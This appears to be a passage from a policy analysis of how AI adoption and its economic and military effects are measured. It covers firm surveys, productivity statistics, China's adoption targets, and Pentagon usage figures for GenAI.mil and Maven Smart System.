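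Spending is another clue to how deeply companies use AI. The median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had 118 employees, and the median planned AI investment for 2026 was $35,000. For a company of that size, this is about $300 per employee, enough for software subscriptions but not for rebuilding many processes. The mean was $8.3 million because a few very large firms planned to spend far more. Analysts should look for redesigned work at those firms first.

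The bureau also asked about training and changes to workflow, which come closest to the fourth grade. Evidence on delegation is weaker still. About two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks, and of those that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. These answers date from the winter of 2025–26, and agents have improved a great deal since. Some organisations are far ahead of the average, as OpenAI's figures on its own researchers showed. The next round of a national survey should ask how many hours of work a firm's agents finish without a person stepping in.

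### The Brookings proposal for an intensity index

Surveys can estimate how many firms use AI but are poor at measuring how much they use it. AI providers can measure how much their customers use it but are poor at estimating how many firms across the economy do. Brookings proposes combining survey and provider data in a Generative AI Intensity Index for the United States.

AI providers already count the tokens or queries they process, because they charge for them. Under the proposal, they would convert these counts into a common unit, the Normalized Token Equivalent, add them up by the customer's industry and region, and share only the totals, without names. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology could set rules for counting and privacy, and regular surveys would keep the index representative. The index could be updated far more often than an annual survey, and firms wouldn't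 have to fill in another form.

With such an index, an analyst could see that 34% of finance firms use AI and whether each firm's use had doubled since last year. The index would help separate the first grade of depth from the later ones. It might also show AI use rising in an industry before productivity did, which would make it easier to judge whether AI caused the productivity gain.

The hardest part is finding a common unit for AI use. Suppose a law firm uses 10 million tokens from an expensive model at $40 per million, and a call centre uses 100 million from a small one at $1 per million. The call centre uses ten times as much AI if use is measured in tokens, but the law firm uses four times as much if it is measured by spending. Weighting tokens by price would at least reflect what customers think the output is worth, but then a price cut would look like a fall in use. Neither method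 separates wasted tokens from useful ones.

Coverage would also be patchy. A claims handler's use of a free personal account wouldn't be counted under insurance. A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has no provider to report its use, and Washington may not be able to persuade Chinese providers to report their customers' use. Even American companies may refuse, because figures on customers by industry would help their competitors. The big cloud providers refused when ChinaTalk asked about Chinese customers. Congress could make reporting compulsory, but a voluntary index would lack data from any large provider that chose not to report.

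### China's targets and the evidence behind them

China has set targets for AI adoption, which the United States hasn't done in the same way. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its "AI Plus" plan, under which the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications is to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The plan doesn't give a formula for the rate. Its category of smart devices includes phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables with AI built in, so the rate could rise a lot as people replace old phones. If 80% of adults owned a phone with an AI assistant and 10% of factories had reorganised work around AI, an official could honestly report either figure as the penetration rate, but only the factory figure would be much use for judging productivity. Meeting the 2027 target will therefore be weak evidence that China is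 turning AI capability into power, unless Beijing publishes what it counted and in which firms.

Official user counts have the same limitation. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. That was more than double the number six months earlier. The count includes students who ask for help with homework but not factory inspection cameras that use AI.

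In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding makes the best-known independent case that Chinese firms lag in adopting AI. Firms mostly reach AI models through the cloud, and American firms' rate of cloud computing use was above 85% in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. In 2020, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their work. A 2023 report by Leiphone, a Chinese technology outlet, found that many industrial companies weren't really using large models, because the models did poorly on specialised tasks and cost too much to adapt. Ding adds that rules on censorship and on where firms may store data make adoption harder.

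Ding's evidence stops in 2024, before cheap and capable Chinese models became common. China's token use has since grown enormously, and some of the obstacles Leiphone described have probably shrunk. But most of the growth in tokens could come from consumer apps and a few big technology companies, so Ding could still be right about ordinary firms. Usage data from American providers can't resolve this, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

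So it is still unclear whether China is ahead or behind. A much better test would be to ask a random sample of Chinese firms with at least 10 employees Eurostat's question, add a question about weekly use, and publish the results by size and industry. If small manufacturers outside the big coastal cities reported using AI at rates close to Germany's, Ding's claim that China has a diffusion deficit would be hard to defend for AI.

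## Looking for AI in productivity and income statistics

Even a perfect survey of Chinese or American firms could show only that they use AI, not that they produce more because of it. Economists look for that effect in productivity statistics, which compare an economy's output with the labour and equipment that went into it. The best-known measure is *labour productivity*, or inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. When it rises, a government has more to tax without anyone working longer hours.

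### How a building boom can look like better technology

Economists split the growth of labour productivity into parts:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + contribution of capital per hour + contribution of labour quality

Capital means equipment, buildings and software. Its contribution is the growth in capital per hour worked, multiplied by the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Labour quality means workers' education and experience, and its contribution is its growth multiplied by labour's share of income. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the growth left over. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) describes TFP as the usual proxy for technological progress. Because TFP is a remainder, however, it also contains every measurement error.

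Suppose that capital earns 35% of national income and that capital per hour grows 2% a year. Better-trained workers add 0.3 points, and TFP grows 0.5%:

0.5 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.5%

Then companies rush to build data centres, and capital per hour grows 5% a year instead:

0.5 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.3 = 2.55%

Labour productivity growth has risen by more than a percentage point without anyone finding a better way of working. A data centre that employs a few hundred people and sells $1 billion of computing a year to foreign customers raises average output per hour by itself. The extra output is real and a government can tax it, but this growth fades when construction stops. The standard measures also don't subtract the cost of replacing AI chips, which is necessary within a few years.

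### The latest American figures

Labour productivity in American businesses outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by an average of 2.3% a year, which is clearly above the 1.5% average between 2007 and 2019 but only just above the 2.2% average since 1947.

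Factories have hardly shared in the growth in overall productivity. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the past year and has grown only 0.3% a year since 2019. It is a better guide than the headline productivity figure to whether the United States could replace weapons faster in a long war.

These statistics also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, and raised the estimate to 4.9% a month later. Earlier in 2026, the bureau lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing its output estimates, which raised estimated average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

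The new estimates of hours may be too low. The bureau checks its employment survey against state unemployment insurance records, and The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* points out that firms leave unauthorised immigrants out of those records. If the number of workers missing from the records has been growing, the bureau is dividing output by too few hours and overstating productivity growth.

### Did AI cause the faster growth?

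Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who has studied computers and productivity since the 1990s, thinks an AI take-off is now visible. Fortune (2026) reports that his evidence includes a February 2026 revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant the economy had kept growing with far fewer new workers than first estimated. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed, and also found no sign of AI in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

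A take-off would show up as fewer hours worked for the same output, but other things can cause that too. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) gives a more informative breakdown. Li works at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, one of the US central bank's regional banks. The labour quality row is what remains after subtracting Li's other figures.

| Percentage points a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
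| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity growth | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| From more capital per hour and harder use of workers and equipment | Not given | About 0.7 | 1.3 |
| From labour quality | Not given | About 0.3 | About 0.5 |
| From TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Growth has risen by one percentage point since the earlier period, and total factor productivity (TFP) accounts for only 0.2 points of that increase. During the computer boom of the late 1990s, TFP alone grew 2% a year.

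The most sceptical account is CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. It cites TFP adjusted for how hard firms work their existing staff and machines. Adjusted TFP grew just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew about 2.5%. Newer data are worse. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, in the year to mid-2026 unadjusted TFP rose 1.1%, but harder use of workers and machines accounted for about 1.5 points:

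1.1 − 1.5 ≈ −0.4%

Adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at a rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Technology doesn't change that erratically, so the decline probably doesn't mean that American businesses became less capable. The adjustment is an estimate, because nobody can observe effort across a whole economy. A single year's figure, whether 0.07% or −0.4%, therefore deserves little weight. The average of 0.7% since 2023 is much better evidence, and it still supports Luck's main point.

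Luck's explanation is that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, expecting demand to return sooner than it did, and later let their workforces shrink. Industries that had held on to the most workers saw the biggest slowdown in hours after 2022. Six measures of industries' exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted neither the slowdown in hours nor faster productivity growth. This is good evidence against a large early effect of AI. But the industry data stop in 2024, before agents could do much useful work, so they can't rule out an effect that began later.

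Luck also reports that growth in the total stock of capital has slowed. This is compatible with Sytsma's finding that the contribution of capital per hour rose from about 0.3 points a year in the 2010s to 0.9 since 2023, if growth in hours slowed more than growth in capital. For example, if capital growth slips from 3% to 2.8% a year while growth in hours drops from 1.5% to 0.2%, growth in capital per hour rises from 1.5% to 2.6%. So some of the capital contribution that people credit to data centres may come from slow hiring.

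The timing is another problem for the idea of an AI take-off. Chad Syverson, a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, dates the acceleration to mid-2022 in an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy organisation. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and investment in AI was still small. Workers were changing jobs and founding businesses at an unusual rate around then, which could explain the start. Syverson thinks AI may be contributing now even if it didn't begin the acceleration. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), written at the Federal Reserve Board, similarly concludes that AI's effect on total productivity has been small and that most of the pickup came before it.

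### Which industries are growing faster

If AI were responsible for the growth in productivity, industries that use it more should have improved more. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed tested this by comparing the 2010s with the period from mid-2022 to mid-2025. They ranked industries by their contribution to national productivity growth and added up the contributions from the bottom. The lowest-ranked industries, which make up 64% of the economy, together contributed no net growth, so the remaining 36% produced all of it.

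AI adoption explained about 19% of the differences in productivity growth between industries, but less than 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national productivity growth had increased. The second figure is the relevant one for judging whether AI is speeding up national growth, because an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its growth. The first figure also doesn't establish that AI caused the faster growth, since fast-improving industries may be more willing to try new tools.

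Syverson ran a similar comparison and found a positive link between adoption and growth that could easily be due to chance. Leaving out retail, which improved a great deal while using little AI, more than doubles the strength of the link. Syverson rightly calls that omission "thin statistical ice", because a large industry that improved with little AI is evidence about other causes of growth.

Other results depend on which years and which measure a study uses. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in information industries has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Li finds that information, finance and education contributed no more to national growth in 2024–25 than they did before the pandemic. Of the four industries that use AI most, only professional services contributed more.

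Çakır Melek and Miller trace much of the improvement within the information and professional services industries to data processing, web hosting, software publishing and computer systems design. Many of these firms sell AI or the computing it needs. Their growth shows that the United States earns money from making AI, but it is little evidence of whether the insurers and factories expected to benefit from using AI are doing so.

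A boom could still be starting. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts recent history into periods of high and low growth. At the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% probability that the economy was in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the model's result was similarly unclear, although the computer boom was already under way. The comparison is a good reason for patience, but it is based on only one earlier boom.

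Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business news outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. At the average rate he gives, labour productivity rose about 14% over that time. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same outlet that, by his own calculations, total factor productivity is shrinking in 2026. Furman's figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence better than either a take-off or no effect.

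### What firms report about their own productivity

Asking firms about AI directly avoids the problem of separating it from everything else that changed. Baslandze and colleagues did this in two ways. They asked finance chiefs how much AI had changed output per worker at their company, then asked separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. From the second set of answers they calculated:

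implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

A firm that credits AI with 1% more revenue and 0.4% fewer staff has an implied productivity gain of 1.4%. On average, the executives perceived a gain of 1.8% in 2025, but their answers on revenue and staff implied only 0.6%. For 2026 they expected a gain of 3.0%, but their answers implied 1.8%.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap exists mainly because better work takes time to bring in revenue. They point out that the perceived gain for 2025 roughly equals the implied gain for 2026 in every sector. But the same executives forecast the 2026 figures, so the match shows only that their beliefs are consistent.

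The executives may also have overestimated the gain. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by the economist Alex Imas, includes a trial by METR in which 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. AI made them 19% slower, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small, and the slowdown is out of date because the tools were from early 2025. But people surveyed about how much AI has helped them could still misjudge it as the developers did.

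Even the implied gain of 0.6% relies on executives' estimates of AI's effect on revenue. It could also overstate the benefit to the country. The gains were most closely associated with using AI to improve products or reach customers. If an insurer uses AI to win customers from a rival, it reports higher revenue, but the rival's loss cancels much of the gain in national output. The rival is unlikely to report that loss as an effect of AI.

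More capital per worker accounted for only about 15% of the gain at the average firm, but capital plays a large part in the national figures. They differ because most firms rent AI. These firms record the subscription as an expense, while a few cloud companies own the chips that run it.

### Why faster tasks don't add up to faster firms

Experiments on single tasks find larger effects, because researchers choose work that suits AI and train people to use it. In the studies that Imas collects, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% to 15% more problems per hour, and nearly 5,000 developers at three companies completed 26% more code changes. Management consultants finished suitable tasks 25% faster, but on a task beyond the model's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without AI.

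Arithmetic explains much of the difference between these results and the national figures. A developer who spends 30% of the week writing code, and now writes it 50% faster, saves a third of that time, or 10% of the week. The firm gains nothing if the developer spends the saved time waiting for a colleague to review the code. In one experiment, 640 small business owners in Kenya got either an AI adviser or an ordinary business guide. The AI adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but stronger businesses did about 15% better with it and weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse.

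### The J-curve

Some economists argue that AI's benefits are larger than the statistics show, because firms are making investments that statisticians don't count. They call this the *productivity J-curve* because measured productivity first dips and then climbs.

Suppose an insurer has 100 staff who settle 100,000 claims a year. It takes ten of them off claims for a year to redesign the process around a model, so the office settles only 90,000. Measured productivity falls 10%. Yet the ten were building something of lasting value, just as if they had built a new office, and statisticians would have counted an office as output. The next year all 100 return to claims and settle 115,000. Measured productivity jumps 28% from the low point:

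115,000 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 1.28

The statistics now overstate the improvement, because part of what is counted as a gain in efficiency is the return on the earlier year's work. Measured over both years, the gain is 15%.

Syverson, who developed the idea with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, writes that the understatement can last well over a decade. Imas cites their estimate for computer hardware and software, which put TFP 15.9% above the official figure once they counted hidden investment. Furman thinks some firms are now in the dip, most have barely started, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to gain a lot from AI.

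The J-curve argument is sound, but people could use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure. It also requires firms to be making large investments that the statistics miss. The median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend only about $300 per employee on AI in 2026, although that leaves out much of the time staff spend learning and reorganising. A fair test is to follow the firms that retrained staff and rewrote their processes in 2024 and 2025. If their productivity has risen no more by the end of 2028 than that of similar firms that didn't, the J-curve will be a poor explanation for AI's small measured effect.

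### Estimating the effect from tasks

Another approach starts from the work that AI could do and calculates what this should be worth:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those where AI pays × cost saving × labour's share of costs

Daron Acemoglu used this formula in 2024 and reached a famously low figure. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP, that using it would pay for 23% of those, and that it would cut their labour costs by 27%:

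0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.66% over ten years

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put higher numbers into the same formula that year and got an estimate ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares both estimates with three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, published by Anthropic's research institute. The scenarios cover the six years to 2030.

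| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those using AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

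Korinek and colleagues state savings in logarithms, so 0.45 means costs fall by about 36%. They project larger effects on GDP than on TFP because higher productivity also attracts investment. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that GDP would be 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher by 2030 than without AI, depending on the scenario. In the extreme scenario, unemployment would reach nearly 12%.

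The two 2024 estimates differ tenfold because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value than Acemoglu for every input, and the differences multiply. Acemoglu's inputs came from research on much weaker systems and now look too low, at least for the tasks AI can do. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which believers in the frontier theory expect to matter most. But the extreme scenario requires AI to be doing about 30% of the economy's tasks within four years, and surveys still show shallow use in most occupations.

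The formula can also give a rough idea of the effect so far. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for about 4% of a working week. If AI were involved in 4% of all work, with Acemoglu's saving and a labour share of 60%, the gain would be:

0.04 × 0.27 × 0.60 ≈ 0.6%

That is close to Furman's half a point. Spread over three years, it comes to 0.2 points a year, too little to detect in statistics this noisy. The latest revision to a single quarter changed the measured level of productivity by about 0.3%.

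Even small differences in productivity growth have large effects on government borrowing. Luck cites official estimates that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would cut American federal borrowing by about $300 billion over ten years. At that rate, the growth Acemoglu estimates would cut borrowing by about $200 billion, and the substantial scenario would cut it by about $1.5 trillion if its growth lasted the full decade. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its forecast for the first time. Luck calculates that the government could have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more than expected if the recent acceleration in productivity turns out to be temporary.

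### Evidence from Europe and China

Some of the best European evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose study Imas summarises, did this for 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where AI should be useful. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Yet in firms that provided a chatbot and training, 19% of workers said it saved them more than an hour a day. The study didn't measure output, so workers may have produced more without being paid for it, or they may have spent the saved time on new tasks, checking the AI's work, or longer breaks.

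A Swedish trial found a much clearer effect. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the other group. Because the assignment was random, this is one of the few cases in which AI's effect on an organisation's main job is not in serious doubt. Most of this effect would probably not show up in national productivity statistics, because statisticians find it hard to value what a hospital produces.

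The evidence from China is thinner. Sytsma cites a 2023 study of Chinese manufacturers in which a 1% increase in the use of AI raised a firm's TFP by 14.2%. At that rate, a 10% increase would more than double a factory's productivity, so something else must explain much of the result. Better-run factories may have bought AI first, for example. Imas describes a study of programmers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, who produced 55% more lines of code with an AI assistant. The gain was concentrated among junior staff. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, because a good programmer often solves a problem with fewer lines.

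National statistics don't settle the comparison with the United States either. China's statistics bureau publishes output per worker once a year, but nothing like the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series. Chinese output per worker also rises when people move from farms to cities, which has nothing to do with AI. For a useful comparison, researchers could ask a similar sample of Chinese firms the questions from the American survey of finance chiefs, then check the answers against tax records. Until then, an analyst can't say which country gains more from each worker who uses AI.

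### Who earns the money from AI

A state can also gain economic power by selling AI abroad, even if its own workers become no more productive. Carollo and colleagues report that companies making AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's gross output. Gross output, like revenue, counts the same money several times as it passes between companies.

Suppose a German firm pays an American developer $100 for access to a model. The developer pays an American cloud company $50 for computing, the cloud company spends $20 of that on chips, and the American chip designer pays a factory in Taiwan $6 to make them. Adding up everyone's revenue gives $176, although the customer spent only $100. To see who earned what, an analyst has to subtract each company's purchases from its sales. That leaves $94 in the United States and $6 in Taiwan. The American share would shrink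 if the developer rented its computing in Malaysia or the designer paid more for scarce factory capacity.

The government doesn't receive the $94. How much it collects depends on how it taxes wages and profits and on where companies declare their earnings. American workers received 52.7% of business output as pay in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. AI may not be the cause, but if it does shift income from wages to profits, a government that relies mainly on taxing wages will gain less from AI than one would expect from the country's growth figures.

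### The trade balance of a data-centre boom

Spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres has raised American output surprisingly little because much of the equipment in them is imported. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If a $10 billion data centre contains $7 billion of imported equipment, building it adds $3 billion to GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that the whole building boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

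Rising share prices add about as much again, because they make people richer on paper and more willing to spend. Together the two raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 points. Furman left out any gains from using AI, so these figures measure spending rather than better ways of working, and they are not evidence of conversion. They would largely reverse if share prices fell and the building stopped.

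The imports are also a weakness, since a blockade of Taiwan could stop many of them. The orders already earn export income for the countries that make the equipment, whether or not American firms ever profit from their AI.

### When customers depend on a supplier

Selling AI gives a state influence over its customers only if they would struggle to replace it. Measuring dependence therefore requires both the share of a country's AI that comes from one supplier and the time it would take to switch. A firm that uses only an American model may be able to switch to a downloaded Chinese one within weeks, and nobody can withdraw a model already on the firm's own servers. A country that gets all its advanced chips from one supplier might need many years to build its own factories.

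By this measure, the United States depends little on Chinese models. Carollo and colleagues cite polling from March 2026 in which fewer than 6% of consumers who used AI chose open models, many of which are Chinese. They note that use of open models is growing much faster among software developers who shop around for cheap models, but those developers could also switch back most easily.

China depends much more on foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimates that chips from foreign companies provide about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese firms. The supplier can't use all of that as leverage, because the chips already in China will keep running until they fail, whether they arrived legally or not. Only the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad is easy to cut off.

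Refusing to sell models to China has so far hurt it less than refusing to sell it chips, because Chinese developers have come closer to matching American models than Chinese chipmakers have to matching Nvidia's chips.

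## Measuring how far armed forces have adopted AI

Business surveys leave out armed forces, so analysts measuring military use of AI depend mostly on what defence ministries choose to announce. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, publishes the most. Its figures mainly cover two systems: GenAI.mil, which gives staff commercial chatbots for office work, and Maven Smart System, which helps headquarters find targets and plan strikes.

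The table ranks the available evidence from weak to strong. *Doctrine* is an armed force's official guidance on how to fight.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts opened, or people who have ever logged in | Staff can reach the system | One curious visit counts as much as daily use |
| Regular users | Staff keep coming back | "Regular" can mean daily or monthly, and a commander can order it |
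| Tokens | How heavily staff use the system | A few people or badly designed agents can produce most of them |
| A permanent budget line | The force expects to need the system for years | Congress may not approve the money, and the force may not spend it |
| Changed staffing, rules and doctrine | Units' work depends on the system | The changes may exist only on paper |

Even the strongest evidence here shows only that an army has integrated AI, not that AI has made it more effective, because an army can reorganise itself around a system that makes it fight worse.

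### How many people use GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced by email that the tool was live on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Deployment was therefore almost complete on the first day, so counting the people with access can't measure any adoption after that.

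In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million of its 3.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 in December, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) also called them daily users. But 1.5 million is almost certainly the number of people who had ever used the platform, GenAI.mil. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in early February that it had had 1.1 million "unique users". The count was 1.2 million in April, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and by late June CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, said over 1.6 million people "have used" it. Michael's figure fits this series of cumulative counts, which can't fall even if everyone stops using the platform.

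The number of prompts (questions or instructions typed into the tool) also makes 1.5 million daily users hard to believe. If 1.1 million people had sent just one prompt each working day from early February to late June, the total would have been:

1.1 million × 100 days = 110 million

The CDAO reported only "tens of millions" of prompts in the platform's first six months, or at most about 60 per user.

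James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave a more useful figure in September. He said that about half a million of the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That is about 17% of the total workforce, which Mazol put at 3 million. By comparison, 12% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs every day in November 2025. The Pentagon's staff may be a little ahead of civilians, but civilian use has probably grown since then.

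Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that figure to the Pentagon's top AI officer. It is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform, so the two figures can't both be accurate counts for the same time. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number in early July, and the Pentagon added two more chatbots at the end of August. Or the 2 million may count some people twice. If it is right, it is the best evidence so far that people keep using the platform. Monthly figures for weekly users would settle whether they do.

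Even the size of the workforce varies between sources. The same 1.7 million people make up 57% of the workforce using Mazol's figure of 3 million, but 49% using Michael's figure of 3.5 million. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) calls them "active users" and puts them at just over 42% of the defence population.

The starting figure of 80,000 is doubtful too. Michael dated it to December 2025, but Mazol to the start of the second Trump administration, almost a year earlier. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* reports that about 700,000 people across the Pentagon used an earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT. The headline *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) refers to growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million, but growth from 700,000 would be 114%.

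### What the office work is worth

Staff use GenAI.mil mostly to write job descriptions, summarise meetings and prepare budgets. Michael's most impressive example was a report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and five with it. Rogelberg gives the number of reports that Congress required from the Pentagon in 2020 as about 1,400. If AI saved 195 hours on every one, the total would be:

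1,400 × 195 = 273,000 hours a year

That is the work of about 140 full-time staff, in a department of 3 million people. The saving would be useful, but it adds almost nothing to fighting strength. Michael was also describing what the tool could do, not the result of a trial. The Next Web notes that the Pentagon has published no error rates or other measures of quality. The saving shrinks if officials have to check every figure in a draft.

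### What Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, originally to spot possible targets in hours of drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the software that came out of the project.

Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A user can select one, compare the distance, time and fuel involved in reaching it with different aircraft or weapons, order a strike, and watch the result. Language models let users ask questions about documents and request possible courses of action. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters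 for the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

Maven therefore matters far more to fighting strength than GenAI.mil does, although it has far fewer users.

### Maven's users and tokens

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says that the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS inferred about 80,000 a year later. Mazol has since given official figures of about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Palantir's rule would predict:

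January: 20,000 × 2^(8/6) ≈ 50,000

September: 20,000 × 2^(16/6) ≈ 127,000

The January figure matches, and growth may have slowed slightly since, so CSIS's 80,000 is a reasonable estimate for the spring. However, neither Palantir nor Mazol said what counts as a user.

User counts will soon become less informative. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has told commands at every level to give authorised staff their own Maven accounts from 1 October 2026. The number of accounts will probably jump whether or not Marines use them.

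Tokens come closer to measuring use. On its busiest day during the 2026 war with Iran, Maven processed about 20 billion, a Pentagon spokesperson told the reporters of Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Dividing by CSIS's estimate gives:

20 billion ÷ 80,000 = 250,000 tokens per user

The average Maven user is not necessarily a power user, even though Breaking Defense gives the same quarter of a million as a heavy day for a civilian power user. The Maven figure comes from dividing a peak day's 20 billion by an extrapolated 80,000 users. Using the official user counts from before and after the war gives an average between 200,000 and 400,000. If only a quarter of the 80,000 account holders logged in that day, they averaged a million each.

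The supposed daily token total for a civilian power user is also low for anyone who runs agents. The 20-step agent in the earlier example processed 420,000 tokens on a single job, which is more than that total.

Maven's peak token use was about 45 times the previous peak (a 4,425% increase). From one month to the next, over a period that included the war, "usage" rose by only 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones. The spokesperson didn't define usage, but if it means people or sessions, most of the extra tokens came from heavier use by each person, such as longer documents or more agents. The token count probably leaves out the image recognition that finds targets, which is the oldest and perhaps the most important part of the system.

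Military use of AI may stop growing for reasons unrelated to its value. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Breaking Defense and others at a conference that his biggest fear was that the department might not keep up with demand for compute. Mazol explained that the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. If token use levels off in 2027, an analyst should find out whether staff lost interest or the secure data centres ran out of chips.

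### Permanent money

Palantir's contract allows the Pentagon to spend nearly $1.3 billion on Maven through 2029, according to Vincent, but that ceiling doesn't show how much the Pentagon has spent. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a *program of record* by the end of September. CSIS explains that this is a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Because it has its own managers and funding, a program of record can continue after the officer who championed it moves to another job, when an experiment might disappear.

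The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related system for managing battles. Outsiders can't tell from that total how much is for Maven, and Congress can approve less. The request also includes nearly $30 billion for "AI Arsenal", a plan for military supercomputers and the infrastructure to run them. An analyst who added up all military AI spending would mostly be counting chips and buildings, which are inputs.

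### What units have stopped doing

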